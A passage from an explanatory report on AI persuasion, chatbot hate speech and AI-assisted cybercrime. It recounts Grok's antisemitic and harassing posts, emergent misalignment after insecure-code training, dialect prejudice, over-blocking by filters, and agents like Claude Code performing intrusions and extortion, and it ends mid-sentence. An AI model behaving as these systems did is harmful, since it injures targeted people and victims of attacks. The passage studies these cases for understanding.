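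Across the conditions tested, a conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. The 7-point figure is more relevant to most propaganda, which people read as articles and comments rather than discuss with a chatbot.

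A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If the initial shift was about ten points, about four points lasted, which is substantial for a single conversation.

The experiments also tested what makes a model persuasive:

- Telling the model about the participant added less than half a point on average, and never more than one point with any method. Personalised propaganda was one of the main fears in 2023, and this result favours the sceptics.
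- Models trained with ten times as much computing gained about 1.6 points.
- A second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies raised a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9. This made it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, which matters because operators can run such a model without a company watching.
- An instruction to use facts and evidence worked better than storytelling or moral appeals, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive.

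The last method had a cost in accuracy. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive conditions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who started out disagreeing. In those conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and nearly 30% were inaccurate, compared with about six claims and 16% on average. (Another language model did most of the checking, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers.)

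The experiments don't support the idea that lies persuade better than the truth. When the team told a model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. The total number of claims predicted persuasion, and counting the false ones separately didn't improve the prediction. More likely, a model told to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts making them up.

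Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in Nature, tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates rather than policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about ten points. The American effects may have been smaller because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning candidates.

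The same ability can correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study in Science, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A fact-checker who examined a sample of the model's claims found almost all of them true. The result counts against the view that evidence can't persuade conspiracy believers. Chatbots could also reduce misinformation overall, if the ones people use argue for what is true.

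### Why an effect in the laboratory may not appear outside it

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and every participant had to exchange at least two messages with the model. They thought the most important open question was whether people would put up with long, demanding political conversations without being paid. A rough way to express the problem is to multiply three quantities:

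$$\text{average shift in a population} = r \times d \times k,$$

where $r$ is the share of people who have the conversation, $d$ is the immediate shift among them, and $k$ is the share of it that lasts. Suppose that 1% of voters talk to a propagandist's chatbot a month before an election. With a shift of 9.4 points, 40% of which lasts, the average voter would move by less than 0.04 points on a 100-point scale. A close election could turn on a small shift, but an operator who struggles to get five reposts is unlikely to reach even 1% of voters.

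The calculation also leaves out competing arguments. In the experiments, nobody argued for the other side during those nine minutes, while voters in a campaign hear from rival candidates, journalists and friends. The experiments measured opinions by survey ratings, and a person can move from 40 to 50 on a question about housing policy and still vote for the same party, or not vote at all.

People can change their opinions without coming to believe anything false. Most of the models' claims in the British experiments were accurate, so some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. To show that AI propaganda misled people, researchers would have to measure belief in specific false claims and compare people who saw those claims with similar people who didn't. Threat reports almost never contain this information, because a company can't tell what the audience believes from an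 operator's prompts.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Many people expected 2024 to bring the "first AI election" in the United States, with voters swamped by fabricated evidence, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Studies after the vote found much less. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, reviewed 78 cases of AI-made content in elections around the world that year. They found that half involved no intent to deceive, and they thought the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms around that year's major elections.

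Both findings are better evidence about images and video than about text. Fact-checkers can often recognise a fake photograph, but a chatbot-written article looks like any other, so Meta's figure may miss much of the AI-written material. But the conclusion that AI did not transform the 2024 elections doesn't depend on catching every case, because enough propaganda to change what voters believed should have been visible in other ways.

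AI was much more common in the 2026 midterms. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported these figures in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) under the claim that AI disinformation was "flooding voters' feeds". The figures don't establish that, because an advertisement can use AI without being false, and spending measures the attempt to reach people, not the result. The average of over $600,000 per advertisement also suggests that campaigns still pay heavily to get their advertisements seen, even when AI makes the pictures cheaply.

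Some of the advertisements were clearly misleading. One showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton, and many didn't disclose that AI had made them. But these were mostly pictures and videos, so they are poor evidence about text from chatbots.

There is no good estimate yet of how AI affected votes in November. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) described a meeting of researchers held days before the vote and wrote that fundamental questions remained about the technology's reliability and effectiveness. Jared Holt, who monitored online political communities, found that the election results raised tensions but did not lead to disruptive activity (Open Measures' *After the Vote*). That is mildly reassuring about behaviour, but a propaganda campaign might persuade people without causing unrest.

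Ordinary chatbots probably reach far more voters than any covert operation does. In a survey that Xinhua cited, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary, but only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Ahmed reported that in tests by the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, popular chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, although most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, including their own. In the formula above, ordinary chatbots are the case in which $r$ is large. The left-wing organisation Run for Something now offers candidates a service that tracks language models' answers about them and recommends ways to change those answers.

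## When and why have chatbots produced hate speech?

In the best-known cases of chatbot hate speech, the company running the chatbot did not want the output, as a propagandist would, and had to work out afterwards what caused it. Hostile users usually contributed, but so did the company's choices about what text the chatbot drew on and which instructions it followed.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017) describes it as a bot that imitated a 19-year-old woman and used people's replies to refine its model of conversation. Users fed it racist and antisemitic remarks, and in less than 24 hours it was praising Hitler. Users could also tell Tay to repeat a phrase, which produced some of its worst tweets without any learning. Microsoft took it down, and two days after the launch the company's head of research apologised for the "unintended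 offensive and hurtful tweets", according to Vanian's *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

Chatbots of ChatGPT's generation don't normally learn this way. Their weights stay fixed between updates, so one user's hateful conversation doesn't change the model that answers the next user. But a model's answer also depends on the text it's given, so a company that includes strangers' posts in that text partly recreates Tay's problem, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with Grok.

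### Grok before July 2025

xAI launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots that Musk considered left-leaning. People on his social network X, formerly Twitter, can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, and Grok can draw on live posts when it writes one.

Grok often contradicted Musk. Retraining a model is slow and expensive, so xAI tried to change Grok's answers through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. *MechaHitler*, a documentary by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, traces this practice to February 2025. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that in that month users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change.

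In May, Grok began bringing up the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. One reply called the claim "highly debated" but also said that South African courts and officials had rejected it. The reply misled readers about a false claim popular with racists, though it did not attack anyone for their race. On 15 May xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. The same month, Grok said it was sceptical that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, which is a form of Holocaust denial.

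Musk wanted bigger changes. In June he complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data and proposed using Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on. The replies included false claims about vaccines and second-hand smoke.

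### Sixteen hours in July

On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend the company instructed Grok in its system prompt to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI made a separate change to the software that feeds text to Grok and accidentally added a set of old instructions. Grok started answering questions about Polish politicians with obscene abuse, which users in Poland noticed before xAI did. According to 80,000 Hours, Grok was supposed to have round-the-clock monitoring by then, but nobody at xAI noticed the problem until the next morning.

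In 2025, a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name and a stolen photograph celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Grok attacked the supposed author and drew attention to her surname. When users asked what it meant, Grok said that people with such names kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. It then recommended Hitler to deal with "anti-white hate" and described camps approvingly. It also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

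xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day and switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the software change. Poland's government said it would report the company to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content because it had insulted the president.

These posts don't show how often Grok wrote hateful text, because people shared the most scandalous screenshots. Grok sometimes praised Hitler when baited and condemned him when asked to follow up. Mowshowitz also warned in *No, Grok, No* that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may leave out part of the user's request. However, the posts were public, which made them more harmful than the same words in a private chat. Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, reported seeing hundreds of posts about himself, including violent sexual fantasies written at users'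 request. In one exchange, Grok suggested how someone might break into his home. This was harassment more than hate speech, but Stancil is the clearest example of an identifiable person hurt by the episode.

### Was the model at fault?

xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". It said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", in words quoted by Wccftech. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the detail. xAI had experimented with the accidentally restored instructions and found three that mattered. They told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way like a human. Together, the company said, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its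 "core values" and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

Musk's explanations varied. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and later he blamed a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it, according to PC Gamer. Both statements fit the apology, but in a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He promised the next foundation model would be much better.

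Musk had used "garbage" in June for text that made Grok disagree with him, so his July post may not contradict xAI as flatly as it seems to. In that post he complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing answers and MechaHitler. He was probably saying that the model swung too easily between extremes, which is still a fault in the model.

The timing supports xAI's explanation. 80,000 Hours found that Grok had answered Polish political questions neutrally on Monday and abusively on Tuesday. In all the reports Mowshowitz had seen, the private version of Grok behaved normally throughout. Futurism cited a person who had worked with Grok models and thought that the base model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the version on X lacked the usual controls.

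Other evidence suggests the software change is only part of the explanation. Mowshowitz collected exchanges from the first days after the 4 July announcement in which Grok, asked about subversive themes in films, said that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood and pushed progressive ideas. That was much milder than praising Hitler, but it was already an antisemitic trope. A user Mowshowitz quoted said the weekend's changes to the prompt had also removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results. And 80,000 Hours saw decent evidence that xAI had quietly given the X version a new model that weekend. If so, the private version's good behaviour is weak evidence about the model behind the posts.

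HeraldNet, in an opinion column, blamed the "politically incorrect" line. Mowshowitz was confident that adding this line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar, and thought that further training of the model was the likeliest cause. He wrote before xAI had disclosed the old instructions, so he couldn't consider them. But he was probably right about the line. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found a version of it in the prompts xAI published afterwards, now with a demand for empirical evidence, and no outburst on the same scale followed. (This is imperfect evidence, because xAI had introduced a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July.)

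An instruction to match the tone of a thread can produce neo-Nazi jokes only if the model has learned them or finds them in the posts it reads. So although xAI was probably right about what changed on Monday night, calling the change "independent of the underlying language model" was misleading about why it had such terrible results. A good test would be to give the same instructions and threads to other companies' models.

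80,000 Hours suggested that Grok's most shocking posts, which were also the most shared, could have pushed its later answers in the same direction, because Grok could search X for current topics. This is speculation about 8 July, but xAI confirmed a very similar effect the following week. Willison (2025) reported that Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the meme and answered "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead of what earlier versions of Grok had said. Grok could pick up users' jokes through a search, whereas Tay's model had changed as it learned from its users.

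In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used to disinfect against typhus. The post was still up two days later and had been viewed a million times, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. Grok later wrote that the post was wrong. Paris prosecutors added it to an existing investigation of X, and investigators searched the company's Paris offices in February 2026, DW reported. It isn't clear what caused the post, but if xAI had really removed the instructions it blamed in July, they can't have been the cause. Grok produced posts denying or distorting the Holocaust in May, July and November under different instructions, which suggests a lasting weakness in the model or in the sources it consults.

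### What training leaves in a model

A developer can deliberately train a model to produce hate speech. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open model on millions of posts from a 4chan forum known for extremism, and it learned to write like the forum's users. He then let it post there without disclosing that it was a machine.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) got hateful answers from a model after training it on examples that contained no hateful text. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. When asked whom it would invite to a dinner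 party, it sometimes named leading Nazis. Other harmful answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans, so hate speech made up only part of the 20%.

Comparison models trained on secure code did not show this effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned more from the apparent intention behind the code than from the code itself. Mowshowitz's rough explanation was that a model trained to act badly in one domain generalises to others, and that internet text associates Nazism with evil more strongly than almost anything else. OpenAI's researchers later found a pattern of activity inside such models that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and reversed the effect with a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

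The accidental instructions already explain much of what happened with Grok. If xAI had also trained the model to be deliberately offensive about politics, this experiment suggests the effects might have spread further than intended, but nobody outside the company knows what that training contained.

Ordinary training leaves prejudice too, and some of it is hard to see. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024), writing in Nature, tested whether language models judge people by dialect. They took about 2,000 tweets in African American English and rewrote each in standard American English with the same meaning. They then asked five models, including GPT-4, what a person who says such a thing is like. For each adjective $x$ they calculated

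$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x \mid a_i)}{p(x \mid s_i)},$$

where $a_i$ and $s_i$ are prompts containing the two versions of tweet $i$, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the adjective. A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with African American English. The prompts never mentioned race.

The adjectives the models most associated with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in experiments with people, and were closest to those from before the civil rights movement. When the team asked GPT-4 explicitly about Black people, its adjectives were much more positive. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted speakers of African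 American English 69% of the time and speakers of standard English 62% of the time. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 28% of speakers of the dialect and 23% of speakers of standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues found that human feedback had not removed this prejudice. It had made the models more positive about Black people when a question mentioned race, which widened the gap between their open statements and their judgments of a speaker. That makes sense, because raters can mark down an insult but can't see that the same model would have judged someone with another dialect more favorably. The experiment involved no hateful sentences, so a hate speech filter would catch nothing. Such a filter would also have struggled with the programs that Piantadosi got from ChatGPT. The 2024 results cover older models, so they don't establish how large the effect is in current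 ones.

### Audits of antisemitism

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has run some of the largest tests of hateful output. Its *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025) found bias in all four models tested: GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Researchers repeatedly asked each model how far it agreed with statements in six categories, collecting 8,600 responses per model. Llama did worst, and was the only model whose lowest score came on a question about the role of Jews in the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory about immigration.

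Asking a model to rate its agreement is easy to run and score, but few people use chatbots that way. The ADL's next test was closer to ordinary use. Between August and October 2025, its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models, including open questions, longer conversations, images and requests to summarise documents. People and AI systems scored how well the models recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist ideas. Swindle reported the scores out of 100 in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. Grok was tested after xAI had removed the instructions it blamed for the chatbot's behaviour in July.

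ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that the models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries, so the 2025 method probably overstated their performance. They were better at rejecting old claims, such as Jewish control of the media, than at countering extremist material. When asked fairly directly, some also wrote hateful text, such as a video script blaming economic collapses on "Jewish-controlled central banks".

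Models lost marks for failing to challenge hateful ideas as well as for producing them, so Grok's score of 21 doesn't mean that 79% of its answers were hateful. The index is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much hate speech people receive.

How well chatbots handle hate speech depends on the language, as it does with false claims. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the ADL tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian, collecting 800 responses to eight prompts. The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* (2026) reported that all four were worse at rejecting antisemitic claims in Persian. When a question used a well-known Persian insult about Jews, the Persian answers mostly treated it as a matter of political science. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian, while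 Grok cited X accounts, including a Star Trek fan's. Eight prompts are too few to measure the size of the gap, but it is unlikely to be chance that all four companies' products did worse in Persian.

### Blocking too much, and disagreeing about what to block

A chatbot that avoids every mention of hatred cannot help a history teacher explain it or someone check whether a rumour about Jews is true. In a 2025 test, the ADL found that models refused questions about Israel more often than questions on other subjects, and counted this as a fault. Developers can therefore be criticised when their chatbots refuse to answer, as well as when they answer badly.

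Over-blocking can also hurt the people it should protect. OpenAI's early filter had flagged neutral phrases about Black women, and the problem goes back to the human judgements that such filters learn from. Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) found that in widely used collections of labelled tweets, people had been more likely to rate a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. Filters trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label those tweets offensive as other tweets. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told the writer's likely dialect. A company that tightens such a filter to stop racist output may silence more Black users.

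Some of the disagreement is about what counts as hate speech. The ADL has a separate category for anti-Zionist content, which it treats as a form of antisemitism. Many Jewish organisations agree that hostility to Zionism is often hostility to Jews. But the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, which a group of scholars published in 2021, holds that opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism is not antisemitic in itself. A model could therefore lose marks from the ADL for presenting such opposition as a legitimate position, even though those scholars would accept the answer. The "anti-Jewish" category, which covers Holocaust denial and claims of Jewish control, is much less disputed, so it gives a fairer comparison between models than the overall score.

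Definitions also differ on how a chatbot should handle hateful material written by other people. Markov and colleagues, who built OpenAI's filter, did not count hateful words as hate speech when they were quoted in order to comment on them. The ADL marked models down for summarising a hateful document without saying that it was harmful or giving counterarguments. A historian may want only the summary, but a teenager who has just come across the document may need the warning, and the chatbot often can't tell which of them is asking.

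## Have chatbots made malicious code more common or more dangerous?

People who ask a chatbot for malicious code usually mean to use it against someone, so in principle researchers can measure the harm by counting victims and financial losses. The three forum cases that Check Point reported from ChatGPT's first weeks had no known victims. By autumn 2026, some security firms were turning victims away because too many were asking for help, and much of the industry blamed AI.

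### Doubts on the criminal forums

Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (November 2023) describes what the British security company found on four prominent criminal forums. On two of them, fewer than 100 posts were about language models, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Many users thought ChatGPT was overrated and no good for writing malware. The researchers found some malware that members had written with AI, mostly on the two forums with less skilled users, but none of it was novel or sophisticated. On the more professional forums, people mostly discussed what might become possible.

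The researchers also counted ten chatbots that people were selling or sharing as alternatives to ChatGPT, most of them aimed at criminals. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in June 2023 and closed in August. Its developer complained of press attention and conceded that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Some forum users said it had been a scam all along. Another of these chatbots cost $90 a month, and a user who tried the demo couldn't get it to write malware. The administrator of one Russian-language forum used an OpenAI model to set up a chatbot for members, but it refused to tell them how to write malware.

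Sophos' follow-up a year later, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, reported a slight shift, with a handful of offenders using AI for spam, research on targets and other repetitive work. The researchers saw only a few crude attempts at malware and no evidence that criminals had used AI to develop new exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). One forum member announced the world's first autonomous AI system for controlling hacked computers, then admitted that it was "a product of my imagination".

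Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas drew on about 100 million posts from underground communities for *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study that CoinGeek dates to March 2026. According to the University of Strathclyde, which co-led the work, many offenders lacked the skills, time or resources to turn AI into new criminal capabilities. AI helped them most with disguising patterns that defenders look for and with running social media bots for harassment and fraud. Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026) added that programming assistants were most useful to people who already had the skills, and that safeguards in the major chatbots were limiting some harmful uses.

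Like Check Point, Sophos had no commercial reason to play down the threat. Its own casework supported the same conclusion. Its research team, posting as sophosxops, wrote that the company's 2026 report on more than 600 cases had found no "AI-driven sea change". But forum posts can miss the offenders who matter most, because a group that has found a profitable use for AI gains little by telling its competitors. Sophos cautioned that the forums did not represent all criminals. Hughes and colleagues were also describing early patterns of use, and the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2026.

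### From fragments of code to whole attacks

AI companies can see the requests that offenders make, which forum researchers can't. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-backed hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used the models for research, translation and basic programming. OpenAI thought that GPT-4 gave them little that they couldn't already get from tools without AI, and Microsoft had seen no particularly novel attacks. In January 2025, Google similarly concluded that its Gemini models were helping state-backed hackers work faster but had not given them new capabilities.

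OpenAI's threat report of June 2025 includes a typical case from this period. A Russian-speaking developer used ChatGPT to write and improve Windows malware a piece at a time, then hid it in a fake version of a tool for video gamers. OpenAI thought the malware had probably reached some computers, but saw no sign of wide distribution. Outside analysts could examine the finished program, but only OpenAI could tell which parts ChatGPT had written. The developer still had to plan the program, put the pieces together and get people to install it.

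Agents can take over much of that work. An agent is a language model that can use other software to carry out a task in several steps. It chooses an action, reads the result and decides what to do next, so the user no longer has to run each piece of code and work out why it failed.

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a criminal who used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude helped with the break-ins, selected which data to take, studied the victims' finances to suggest a ransom and wrote the demands. The sums demanded don't show who paid, so they don't measure the damage.

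The same report contains the clearest case of a chatbot supplying skills that an offender lacked. A seller based in Britain offered ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200, and Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built or repaired its core parts without Claude. Anthropic's records can show how much help the seller needed, but not what the buyers did with the ransomware.

A third case, which Anthropic published in November 2025, was more controversial. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Hallucination was a problem for the attackers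 too, since Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

Only Anthropic can check the 80% to 90% figure, which comes from its records of the group's sessions. It named no victims and published none of the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers, and several outside researchers criticised it for this. Its motives are also mixed, since such a case is bad publicity for Claude but also an advertisement for its abilities. Even if Claude did that much of the work, the group may have succeeded because of the few decisions that its members made themselves.

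That same month, Google described malware that queried a language model while running, and said that Russian military hackers had used one such program in Ukraine to collect documents. Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported the same program in July, so this case has more than one source. Google considered another program of this type experimental and saw no sign that it could break into anything.

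In these cases, the models' contribution grew from lines of code in 2024 to most of an operation by late 2025. As with propaganda, threat reports can't show how common such operations were, and by 2026 many attackers had moved to models that no company was monitoring.

### The autumn of 2026

In July 2026, someone posted a penetration-testing program called Artex on the code-sharing site GitHub. In penetration testing, security specialists attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Artex coordinates several agents that survey a target, break in and write up the results with little human direction. Microsoft found that attackers can connect it to almost any language model, including versions with their safeguards removed (Okeke, 2026, *FBI warns AI can carry out cyberattacks in hours that take humans*).

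Microsoft also reported that a group it calls Storm-0940, which it has previously described as Chinese, used Artex in a campaign that produced more than 151,000 failed login attempts, at times 2,900 a minute. In a separate attack it described, an agent went from looking for access keys that developers had left in public code to copying a company's secrets within five minutes. The company kept those secrets in Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft was well placed to time the theft, but outsiders can't check its account of how much the agent did unaided.

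On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The title of the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) summarises the finding. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers were combining testing programs like Artex with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The results ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

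According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents gave a typical attacker no new capability, yet it also called them "an uplift in capability". Both descriptions can be right, because an attacker who searches faster will find a weakness sooner without knowing any new techniques. The agents work quickly and cheaply, search exhaustively and adjust at once when something fails. They are also noisy, which makes them fairly easy to detect for now.

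Attackers may need to do little themselves. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference about an attack on a health care organisation in Argentina, in which the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. Loui said that CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents, and that even older open models were good enough for many of them.

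The NCSC's statement was somewhat surprising because on 3 November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, had reported that software companies were finding far more flaws with AI, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two accounts may be about different weaknesses. Attackers were apparently making little use of the newly discovered flaws, while agents were finding forgotten keys and old systems that owners should have fixed long before. It may also take an agency several weeks to recognise that scattered incidents have the same cause.

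Japan's figures are the most dramatic. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day between April and June. The total from 1 April to 16 October was 2,094, already above the 1,256 for the whole previous financial year.

But the regulator counted reports, and one attack on a cloud provider can make many of its customers file one each. Companies have to report a breach within a few days of discovering it, so some of the October reports may concern earlier break-ins. The regulator also didn't measure the role of AI, and Nippon.com wrote only that many of the breaches "are thought" to have involved it. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* attributed the rise to AI removing the language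 barrier that had protected Japanese companies from foreign hackers. Chatbots could already write good Japanese in 2023, so this could explain a gradual increase since then, but not such a sudden one. The spread of agents fits the timing better, since monthly reports first passed 200 in July, when Artex appeared, and kept rising, but the matching dates don't show that agents caused the increase.

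Reuters surveyed 16 firms that respond to attacks, sell technology or provide insurance, and Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries the results. Many put the October increase in breaches at between 30% and 100%, compared either with a year earlier or with the rest of 2026. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, opened with the statement that breaches had doubled, which was only the top of that range. The figures for individual firms differ a lot:

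| Firm | What it reported for October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled from a year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents more than double the 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% from a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% from a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% from a year earlier, with severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% from a year earlier |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, billable hours up 23% |
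| Huntress | Incidents flat |

Some other firms counted requests for help instead of confirmed attacks. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, saw requests triple, and the consultancy GuidePoint Security saw calls from regular customers rise fivefold. Requests exaggerate a rise in attacks when firms are fully booked, because a victim Sygnia turns away will call another firm and be added to its total. News of attacks also makes nervous companies more likely to call. The firms have a commercial interest in alarming customers, although Rapid7, Sophos and Huntress reported less alarming results. Most firms reported increases, so the rise was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

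The American government's account is serious but gives few details. On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks using automated AI tools, but gave no number. According to Constantin (2026) in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, the FBI listed 102 internet addresses and other traces of Artex. Companies can look for these in their records, which makes the warning easier to test than Anthropic's report on the Chinese group.

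### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Claims Journal mentions the theft in its account of a "Black October" of breaches attributed to AI tools. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to the security news site The Record. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

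The tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in a November interview with The Jerusalem Post that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On this view, Binance's decision to give an AI tool so much access mattered much more than the thieves' use of AI.

North Korean hackers could already steal on a large scale. The FBI also held them responsible for taking about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. An investigator trying to determine what AI contributed to the Binance theft would need to know whether the thieves could have reached the money without the hijacked tool, and how much longer that would have taken. Their months of preparation suggest that they had patience and other options, but this is a guess. The answer isn't clear from the public accounts, and Binance has a reason to describe the attack as sophisticated.

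Estimates of losses from AI-assisted attacks depend heavily on whether the Binance theft counts as one. If 1,000 other AI-assisted attacks in the same month cost their victims an average of $500,000, they would total $500 million, less than a tenth of the Binance theft. Including the theft would therefore raise the month's total more than tenfold.

### More offenders, faster work, new attacks or greater losses?

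AI could make cybercrime worse in four ways, and it helps to write total losses as

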